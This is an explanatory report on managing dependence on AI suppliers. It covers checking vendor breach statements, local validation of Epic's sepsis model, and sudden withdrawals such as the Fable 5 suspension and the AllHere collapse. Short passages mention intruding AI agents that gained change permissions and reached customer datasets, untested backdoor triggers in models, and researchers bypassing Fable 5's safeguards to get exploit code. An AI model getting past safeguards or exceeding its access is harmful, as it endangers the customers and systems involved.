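A buyer can ask its supplier for a bill of materials, signed releases, hashes published somewhere other than the download site, and logs of access to the buyer's own data. It can also ask when the supplier last rebuilt its system from clean copies and how long that took. For a model, it can ask where the training data came from and which checkpoints the supplier keeps. A supplier may withhold some of this as a trade secret, but it should at least be able to explain how it would replace a poisoned model.

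Some statements from the two incidents are easy to test, while others have to be taken on trust:

| Statement | What a buyer can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The official LiteLLM container image was unaffected | The version and hash of LiteLLM inside its own copy | Copies it never kept |
| Earlier LiteLLM releases are clean | Its copy's hash against the published list, and the package against the public source code | Whether the source code has an undiscovered fault |
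| Hugging Face's public models show no evidence of tampering | Current files against hashes it recorded before 11 July | Models it had never downloaded |
| The agents accessed five customer datasets | Activity on its own account, as far as the site shows it | Hugging Face's internal logs |
| A model contains no backdoor | Its behaviour on known triggers | Triggers nobody has thought of |

LiteLLM states that it audited every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 across PyPI and its container images, but its published list of PyPI hashes starts at 1.81.3. A company that installed 1.80.0 from PyPI can't check its copy against the list and would have to compare the package with the source code instead.

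Hugging Face's assurances also need careful reading. Dubach points out that the agents had obtained permission to change things, and that the company found that no unauthorised software change had shipped. It also found no bulk copying of databases in the records it examined. These findings don't show that the agents were unable to make changes or that no data left. A useful statement specifies which systems and dates the investigators examined and which logs were missing.

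Companies' first statements about a break-in often change, too. Fireworks, which runs and trains models for customers, reported a break-in in October and later admitted that the intruders had gone further than it first announced, viewing some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights. At least nine AI development platforms reported intrusions that month, according to the security company Wiz, cited by Clubic. A buyer's contract should therefore require updates until the investigation ends, and the buyer should replace its keys without waiting for the final report.

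## Hospitals and a bought sepsis alarm: testing a system one did not build

A supplier's accuracy figures are easier to check than its account of a break-in, because the buyer holds much of the evidence. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and a hospital that buys a sepsis alarm can find out within weeks which patients developed the condition. Yet according to Fierce Healthcare, hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published what they called its first independent validation.

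Epic Systems sells the software in which many US hospitals keep patient records. Its sepsis model, released in 2018, uses those records to score each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to research cited by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

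A hospital that has never tested its sepsis alarm doesn't know the normal level, $Q_0$, on the alarm's performance curve, so it can't tell whether the alarm has got worse or was poor from the start.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert when the score reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Their totals imply these counts:

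| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, was 83%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients with an alert who had sepsis, was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, was 95%, only slightly above the 93% of all patients who did not have sepsis.

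All four figures depend on the threshold, but the AUC doesn't. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen case of sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen hospitalisation without sepsis. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 got timely antibiotics anyway. An alert could have helped the other 183, who were one in 38 of all the patients the model flagged.

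### How the value of an alert depends on the patients

With prevalence $\pi$ (the share of patients who develop sepsis), sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

At Michigan the prevalence was 6.6%, which the paper rounds to 7%. If the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same elsewhere, the PPV would change as follows:

| Prevalence | PPV | Alerted patients per case found |
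|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 26 |
| 6.6% | 12% | 8 |
| 15% | 25% | 4 |
| 30% | 45% | 2 |

A hospital with few cases of sepsis would therefore get many more false alarms per case from the same model. Moving the alarm to an intensive care unit, where sepsis is more common, may not solve this, because sensitivity and specificity rarely stay the same. Where sepsis is common, the patients without it are often very ill and also set off alerts. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

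### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, gave two reasons in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic and the study defined sepsis differently.

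The first model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so some high scores may have reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It said their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes Epic's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

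Epic was right that different staff need different thresholds. But changing the threshold can't raise the AUC, and a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases. The 183 patients are a better argument for the alarm, since some of them might have died without early treatment. Whether they justify 6,971 alerts depends on what else the staff would have done with the time spent on those alerts.

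Later results suggest that Michigan was not an unlucky exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between sites (99.7%) was beyond what chance would explain. AUCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. With a spread that wide, a hospital could learn little about its own alarm from even an accurate national average.

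### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each buyer can train it on its own past patients. Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found that it had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old version, in the emergency department of a hospital serving mainly poorer patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then tested the updated model on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases in the analysis.

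| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site; the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The thresholds matter more to a buyer than this improvement. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown that it was missing the rest.

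Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then (last row of the table). At Michigan, this left 70% of cases, and the alarm caught 60% of those, or 42% of all cases. An alarm could hardly have given much warning for the excluded patients, but a hospital still needs another way to find them.

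The results may also slightly overstate the model's performance. It was already in use, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the study's definition of sepsis. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites. All four had also trained the model on their own patients first, so the study can't show how it performs without local training.

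The 2021 results are still relevant. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### What COVID-19 did to the alerts

A test can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

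If the drop in patients had included only those who never set off alerts, the hospitals would have had 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were more likely to set off the alarm, probably because they were sicker or had COVID-19.

The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so they couldn't say how many of the extra alerts were false. Even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused its alerts when nurses reported that there were too many.

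### Running the alarm silently

Local validation means testing a bought system on the buyer's own data before and during use. The safest way to begin is a silent trial, in which the system scores real patients but the staff treating them don't see the scores, so the alarm can't change the care it is being compared with. Dutta and colleagues ran such a trial of the new version of Epic's alarm at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. They trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024.

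Before the trial, the hospital has to decide who gets the alert, what that person should do, and by when. It also has to choose a definition of sepsis, because a hospital that chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the alarm look best. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Someone should also read a sample of records to check that the computer has identified cases correctly, as the Boston team did with 35 patients.

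The hospital next compares the alarm with current practice by recording, for each patient, when the score first crossed the threshold and when staff first acted on their own suspicion. In Boston, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not change the AUC for Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model. Counting only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The alarm was thus less useful before anybody was worried, when a warning would help most.

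The AUC can differ just as much between subgroups. About 68% of the Boston visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. They are easy to tell apart from very ill patients, which raises the overall AUC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The hospital should check the alarm's performance separately for each type of ward and each age, sex and ethnic group.

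A silent trial can't show whether patients do better with the alarm. Dutta and colleagues found just one study suggesting that Epic's original model improved outcomes. In it, Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after the alerts began. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

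### How many cases a test needs

The number of sepsis cases limits a test more than the number of patients. To estimate a sensitivity $s$ to within a margin of $e$ either way, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{e^2}$$

cases. If the true sensitivity is around 60%, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 92 cases, and a margin of 5 takes 369. A hundred cases is a common minimum, and it is enough to tell a sensitivity of 33% from one of 60%, but not 55% from 60%. At a prevalence of 3%, a hundred cases means about 3,300 patients.

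Testing subgroups takes more cases. By the formula used earlier for canary sets, a hospital needs about 170 cases in each group to show that an alarm catches 60% of cases in one and 45% in the other. The Boston results include an extreme example of too few cases. Among 1,397 women admitted through the maternity service, there was only one case of sepsis under each of two definitions. The AUC was 0.80 by one definition and 0.04 by the other, both with narrow confidence intervals, but neither figure is meaningful because each rests on a single case.

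The two smallest hospitals in the Boston trial had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so one hospital of that size would need most of a year to collect 100. It can estimate the PPV sooner, because that requires checking only patients with alerts. About 450 of these patients are enough to measure a PPV of 12% to within 3 points. But a good PPV doesn't show how many cases the alarm misses.

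### Setting a threshold and a stopping rule

A lower threshold catches more cases but creates more work. In Boston, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases, and 21% of all visits reached it. That is about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, about one in nine of whom has sepsis. If each check takes a nurse ten minutes, nurses spend about 42 hours a day on these checks.

To decide whether this is worthwhile, a hospital can calculate the net benefit,

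$$\mathrm{NB} = TP - w\,FP$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct alerts, $FP$ the number of false ones, and $w$ the cost of a false alert as a fraction of the benefit of a correct one. Take Michigan's 843 correct and 6,128 false alerts. If finding one case is worth ten needless checks, $w$ is 0.1 and the net benefit is 230 cases. If it is worth only five, $w$ is 0.2 and the result is −383, so the hospital would be better off without the alarm. And if only the 183 patients without timely antibiotics count as a benefit, finding one of them has to be worth at least 37 needless checks.

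The hospital should agree in advance when to switch the alarm off. One possible rule is to pause and review it when the share of patients with alerts stays 50% above its usual level for a week. Across the 24 hospitals, that rule would have triggered a pause by the end of the third week after the first COVID-19 case, only days before Michigan acted. The rule doesn't depend on exhausted nurses finding time to complain. But it could silence correct alerts just when patients are sickest, so the review has to be quick, and staff need another way to screen for sepsis in the meantime.

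The alarm needs a new test whenever the model or the patient population changes, such as after a software update, retraining, a merger with another hospital or the arrival of a new type of patient. Drift statistics can help show when the population has changed. Repeat tests are harder once staff rely on the alarm. The four health systems in the 2026 study couldn't run both versions silently, because they needed one of them for patient care. They switched to the new version and kept calculating the old version's scores in the background. A more cautious hospital would keep using the old version and run the new one in the background until it passed.

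### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals in *Health Affairs* (2025). About 65% used predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

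In the next round of the survey, in 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. The gains were among hospitals that belong to larger groups, where the share rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals, it fell from 44% to 41%. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and "tested" could mean anything from a six-month silent trial to a few hours of checks in a spreadsheet.

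Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were also more likely to test. But hospitals that buy a finished product have more reason to check it, because those that build a model have at least designed it around their own patients. In the University of Minnesota's summary, Nong similarly warned that products bought "off the shelf" may not suit local patients.

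### Evidence to request from the supplier

A hospital that can't run a large trial can still ask good questions, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) lists what to ask. The council is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the US government. Hospitals, insurers and device makers contributed to the guide, which is voluntary. The table applies four of the guide's subjects to a sepsis alarm.

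| Subject | Questions for the supplier | What the hospital can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training population | Which hospitals and years did the data come from? How did you define sepsis? | Its own patients' ages, conditions and sepsis rate |
| Known failures | Where has the model done badly? Have you ever withdrawn a version? | The experience of existing customers |
| Monitoring | How do you detect falling accuracy, and how soon do you tell customers? | Alerts per patient each week |
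| Dependencies | Which inputs, outside models and cloud services does it need? | What happens in a test system when an input is missing |

Hospitals that asked these questions about Epic's first model would have learned useful things. Healthcare Innovation reports that the company developed it on more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, so the data were at least three years old when Michigan's test period began. A hospital that asked how the model defined sepsis would have learned about the billing codes. A hospital that asks about the second model's inputs should learn about the missing blood counts, and if its laboratory is slow, it would know to expect trouble.

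The guide recommends more scrutiny for riskier systems, but a sepsis alarm is hard to classify. The guide rates decision support as medium impact if clinicians make the final choice, and models that influence treatment planning as high impact. A hospital would do well to choose the higher category, because clinicians cannot overrule an alarm that fails to go off.

The guide also tells hospitals to assess AI they already have, since suppliers sometimes add it to existing products through updates. An alarm added to patient-record software this way may never go through a purchasing review.

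### Trade secrets and small buyers

Suppliers often treat details of their models as trade secrets. Wong, Otles and colleagues complained in 2021 of "an underbelly of confidential" performance documents that nobody had reviewed independently. Epic answered that its customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy measurements. Both can be true, because the documents were open to customers but not to outside researchers, who might have spotted the problems sooner.

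A hospital can test a sepsis model whose workings are secret, because a silent trial needs only the model's scores and the patients' outcomes. An editorial published with the Michigan study in 2021 warned that more complex models might be impossible for hospitals to validate themselves. Epic's second model is more complex, yet hospitals have measured its accuracy without trouble. A supplier can reasonably keep its code private, but it has no comparable reason to withhold the definition of sepsis, the list of inputs or the results at other hospitals. A buyer needs these to understand why an alarm fails. The list of inputs alone would have shown that Epic's first model relied partly on antibiotics.

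Bargaining power is a harder problem. The guide describes suppliers that insist on one-sided terms, and a rural hospital can't credibly threaten to replace its whole records system over one alarm. The guide suggests a short set of essential questions for small organisations. This is realistic given their workload, but it gives suppliers no new reason to answer.

Hospitals can pool their test results without the supplier's cooperation. In the 2026 study, each health system analysed its own data with the same definition of sepsis and the same 60% target, and the researchers then combined the results. No patient records left any site. Ten small hospitals with 50 cases a year each could pool 500 cases in a year this way, enough to measure overall sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points. One of them, or a university, could write the analysis for all ten. They should first check that their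 contracts allow them to share test results, because even the guide's suggested terms include keeping those results confidential.

Pooling works best among similar hospitals. The average of the four thresholds in the 2026 study was about 29, which would have suited Oregon. At Michigan it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and at Emory and MetroHealth it would have set off more alerts than needed to reach the 60% target. A small hospital can use the pooled result to decide whether the alarm is worth having, then set the threshold from its own scores and review its own alerts to estimate the PPV. If it can't do that, it can leave the alarm off and keep screening patients as it did before.

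## Two suppliers that stopped: Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and a Los Angeles school chatbot in 2024

A buyer may get no warning when a supplier withdraws an AI system, whereas a hospital that turns off its sepsis alarm can choose the day and arrange for staff to screen patients instead. On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 came back 19 days later. Two years earlier, the Los Angeles school district lost a chatbot called Ed because AllHere Education, the start-up that built it, collapsed.

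### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 17:21 Eastern time that Friday, effective immediately. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 00:25, seven hours after the order arrived.

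The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 (anyone can download its weights), could find the same vulnerabilities. Nearly all public information about the government's reason comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

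| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | Everyone | Selected partners |
| 12 June | US directive | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Government approves a partial return | Nobody | Some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Nobody yet | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Users of Anthropic's own products, worldwide | Some US organisations, with others to follow |

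The organisations that got Mythos 5 back early operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to GovCon Wire. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A programming team that moved back on 1 July therefore had good reason to rerun its canary set first.

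Buying the same model through another company's cloud is a reasonable precaution against an outage, but it did not help against the order. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access in all regions. Anthropic's other models all stayed available, so the easiest replacement was Opus 4.8 from the same supplier, though a wider order could have cut off that model too.

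### What users lost

There is little evidence of how much harm the suspension did. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model used by hundreds of millions of people, but it had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have built much on it. The most likely exceptions are companies whose software automatically switches to the newest model. National Law Review suggested that businesses search their systems for model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that still pointed to Fable 5.

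TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion article by a director at the software support company Origina, claims that many organisations lost a business-critical capability, but doesn't name any of them. There is better evidence of lost trust. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck says security leaders are now wary of hosted models that can disappear from the global market.

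The suspension hardly shows in Anthropic's availability figures because claude.ai kept running, though without the model that some customers wanted. In late August, the company reported 99.36% availability for the site over 90 days that included the whole suspension. Counting the days of the suspension as downtime would have lowered the figure to about 80%.

### Ed and the collapse of AllHere

The Los Angeles Unified School District launched Ed, a chatbot supplied by AllHere, in March 2024 to support pupils and parents. By July, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was off, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*. The district had paid about $3 million of a contract worth up to $6 million. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that August.

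In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). The case concerns AllHere's investors rather than the school district, and an indictment is not a finding of guilt.

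Unlike Fable 5's customers, the school district that bought Ed had a finished product, and it lost the company that ran and maintained it. Sahil Agarwal, who runs the AI security company Enkrypt AI, told IT Brew that clients should ideally be able to switch suppliers "in a matter of seconds". A single question to a language model can be sent to another supplier that quickly, but replacing a chatbot connected to a school district's records takes months, because the new supplier has to rebuild the connections and the district has to run another procurement.

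Jud Dressler of the risk company Resilience told IT Brew that Ed shows why buyers need to check that a supplier can keep delivering as well as that it is secure. A basic check is how long the supplier's money will last. A start-up that has $2 million in the bank and spends $400,000 a month more than it earns will run out in five months. A customer can ask for audited accounts before signing and for the supplier's cash balance every quarter.

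Such figures help only if they are accurate. Prosecutors allege that AllHere's founder deceived its investors, who usually see more of a company's accounts than a customer does. The district would have been safer paying in stages for work it had already received and tested, since that limits the loss even if the accounts are false.

A former AllHere engineer told The 74, an education news site, that the chatbot shared pupils' information with outside companies unnecessarily and processed some of it overseas, against the district's rules. A buyer can check for this before launch by asking for a list of every company that receives data and tracing an invented pupil's record through the system. It needs to do this early because a supplier that has furloughed most of its staff may have nobody left to find the data, return it or confirm its deletion.

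### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A supplier may also end a contract because its customer has a new owner. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide any new ones before then. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that the contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

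The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

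Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at only about 5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic also said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models by entering their own API key or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. But a personal key wouldn't have restored everything, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026), because several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on model access that runs through Cursor itself.

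A team that spent October moving away from OpenAI's models did work that turned out to be unnecessary, although nobody outside the two companies could have known that. Testing the move in September and then waiting would have taken less work. A team that knew it needed ten days to switch could have waited until 2 November and still met the deadline.

### Ordinary retirements

Suppliers also retire old models routinely, partly to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Notice can depend on how the buyer accesses the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, but restored it for paying users after complaints. Companies that used GPT-4o through the API were unaffected.

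If a supplier retires each model 18 months after its launch, a company with six systems on different models will face an average of four migrations a year. These migrations are a nuisance, but a company that does them routinely will already have the tests and people it needs if a model disappears without warning.

### Making a supplier replaceable

Substitutability is how quickly and at what cost an organisation can replace a component while the service continues. Bank regulators in the UK and EU use it to classify suppliers. Failover within minutes requires a backup that is already running. Substitution includes the slower work of choosing, adapting and contracting for a replacement, much of which a buyer can do in advance.

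An interface layer keeps the details of any one model in one place. The insurer's other software requests only a category for a claim, and a small program converts that request to the current model's format. Changing models then requires editing one program instead of forty. The layer can't make two models behave alike, though, and restricting it to features that every supplier offers may sacrifice the ones that made a model worth buying. The insurer might reasonably use a feature that some suppliers lack if it has decided what to do without it.

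The buyer should also keep its own copies of its instructions, examples and graded test questions. Popular AI also lists project rules, tools, memory and agent workflows as things that may work only with one supplier. The insurer can use its canary set to measure a new model in an afternoon. If its staff wrote the instructions in a supplier's web console and never copied them out, they may have to rewrite them from memory.

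Exported data has to be usable elsewhere. Many AI search tools convert each passage of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings from one model don't work with another, so the buyer needs the original text to create new ones. For ten million passages of 500 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens, this would cost only $500 at $0.10 per million tokens, but it would take about 42 hours at two million tokens a minute. A buyer usually can't take away a fine-tuned version of a hosted model either, but it can keep the training examples and use them to fine-tune another one.

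A second model is ready only when it has passed the buyer's tests and legal and security reviews. The reviews can take longer than the engineering. For example, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so a company that has promised its clients immediate deletion couldn't accept the terms.

An open-weight model running on the buyer's own computers is the only replacement that no supplier can switch off. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since then, and an average across many benchmarks doesn't show how well a model sorts insurance claims. For a simple task, a model that is a year behind may be good enough. The buyer also needs hardware and someone who can run the model, and both take time to find after a shutdown.

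Open-weight models also carry political risks. Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit*, which relies on CNBC's reporting, describes a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees found no American open-weight model that matched the price and quality buyers wanted, and they proposed barring models developed in China from federal systems and contract work. Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on China's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore moving away from Chinese models. A company can keep running such a model indefinitely and still lose the government customers who use it.

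### A substitution test

A substitution test is a rehearsal in which the buyer treats a supplier as gone and measures what replacing it involves. The insurer could run one like this:

1. Choose a system and declare its model unavailable from a certain hour, in a copy of the system that doesn't affect customers.
2. Find everything that uses the model, including products from other suppliers that depend on it.
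3. Connect the replacement and adapt the instructions, using only material that the insurer holds itself.
4. Run the canary set through both models.
5. Complete the contract, security and data protection approvals that a real switch would need, or get a realistic estimate from the people who give them.
6. Send a small share of real work to the replacement, then switch back and keep its settings.

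The test measures the days needed to switch, the quality lost and the cost. The insurer should count calendar days, because customers also wait through weekends and committee meetings. If engineering takes three days and approvals take another six weeks, the switch takes more than six weeks.

If an engineer spends eight days on the change at £600 a day, and clerks spend 25 hours grading 500 answers at £30 an hour, the switch costs £5,550. The insurer should add any difference in the two models' running costs, which may soon exceed that sum.

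The insurer can't conclude that two models are equally good just because the difference between them isn't statistically significant. Suppose both models answer the same 500 questions, with 30 that only the usual model gets right and 20 that only the replacement gets right. The replacement scores 2 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 points better to 4.8 points worse. If the insurer can tolerate a loss of up to 4 points, it needs a bigger test. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4 points worse, which is within that limit.

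The performance curve combines the speed and quality of a switch. Suppose the usual model's accuracy is $Q_0$, clerks correctly handle a share $q_c$ of the work while the insurer is switching, and the replacement's accuracy is $q$. If the supplier is gone for $T$ days and switching takes $s$ days, the loss in days' worth of correct answers is

$$L = s\,(Q_0 - q_c) + (T - s)(Q_0 - q)$$

as long as the replacement is ready before the supplier returns. The table uses invented test results, with $Q_0 = 0.95$ and $q_c = 0.40$.

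| Replacement | Days to switch | Accuracy | Loss over 19 days | Loss over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.5 | 201 |
| Older model from the same supplier | 1 | 90% | 1.5 | 19 |
| Rival's model | 10 | 93% | 5.7 | 13 |
| Open-weight model, hardware not yet bought | 30 | 88% | 10.5 | 40 |
| Older model at once, rival's from day 10 | 1, then 10 | 90%, then 93% | 1.2 | 8 |

The older model is the better choice unless the suspension lasts more than 160 days. Since nobody knows at the start how long a suspension will last, the insurer does best to switch to the older model at once and prepare the rival's model at the same time. The open-weight model would have been useful during the Fable 5 suspension only if the hardware had already been in place.

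If an unnoticed wrong answer does more than six times the harm of a missing one, the insurer should instead let the clerks work alone until the rival's model is ready, because the older model's errors would do more harm than the delays.

### What a service-level agreement covers

A service-level agreement (SLA) sets out the service a supplier promises and what the customer gets if the supplier falls short. For hosted AI models, the main promise is usually availability, sometimes with a limit on response times. Availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the supplier misses the target, it usually credits the customer's bill.

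These credits are small compared with the harm. A customer that spent £500 a day on Fable 5 for the three days before the suspension would get £375 under an agreement that refunds 25% of the bill when availability drops below 99%. Even that is doubtful, because many agreements exclude events outside the supplier's control, which could include a government order. If the agreement measures whether the API responds, rather than whether a particular model does, there may also have been no downtime to compensate.

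SLAs rarely cover the quality of answers, because a supplier with thousands of customers can't know what counts as a right answer for each of them. But a large buyer can negotiate a clause based on its own test questions. For example, if accuracy on an agreed set of 500 claims falls below 90% in two consecutive runs, the supplier has to investigate within two days and the buyer may end the contract without penalty. The two sides also have to agree who grades the answers, and the buyer should keep the questions secret so the supplier can't tune the model to them.

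Estela Lauricella-Thota of the consultancy Cognizant told IT Brew that companies should define service levels for each part of a critical process. This matters when a product depends on several suppliers. If it needs a model, a database and a login service that are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, it will be available at most 99.7% of the time unless it has fallbacks.

### Notice and audit rights

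A notice period helps only if it is longer than the time the buyer needs to switch. The insurer that needs six weeks for approvals and another four for engineering can't replace a model in 60 days. It can negotiate a longer period or get the approvals in advance. The problem is worse for customers further down the chain. If a model's supplier gives a software company 60 days' notice and that company takes 40 days to tell its own customers, those customers have only 20 days to switch. Each contract should therefore require the supplier to pass on warnings within a few days.

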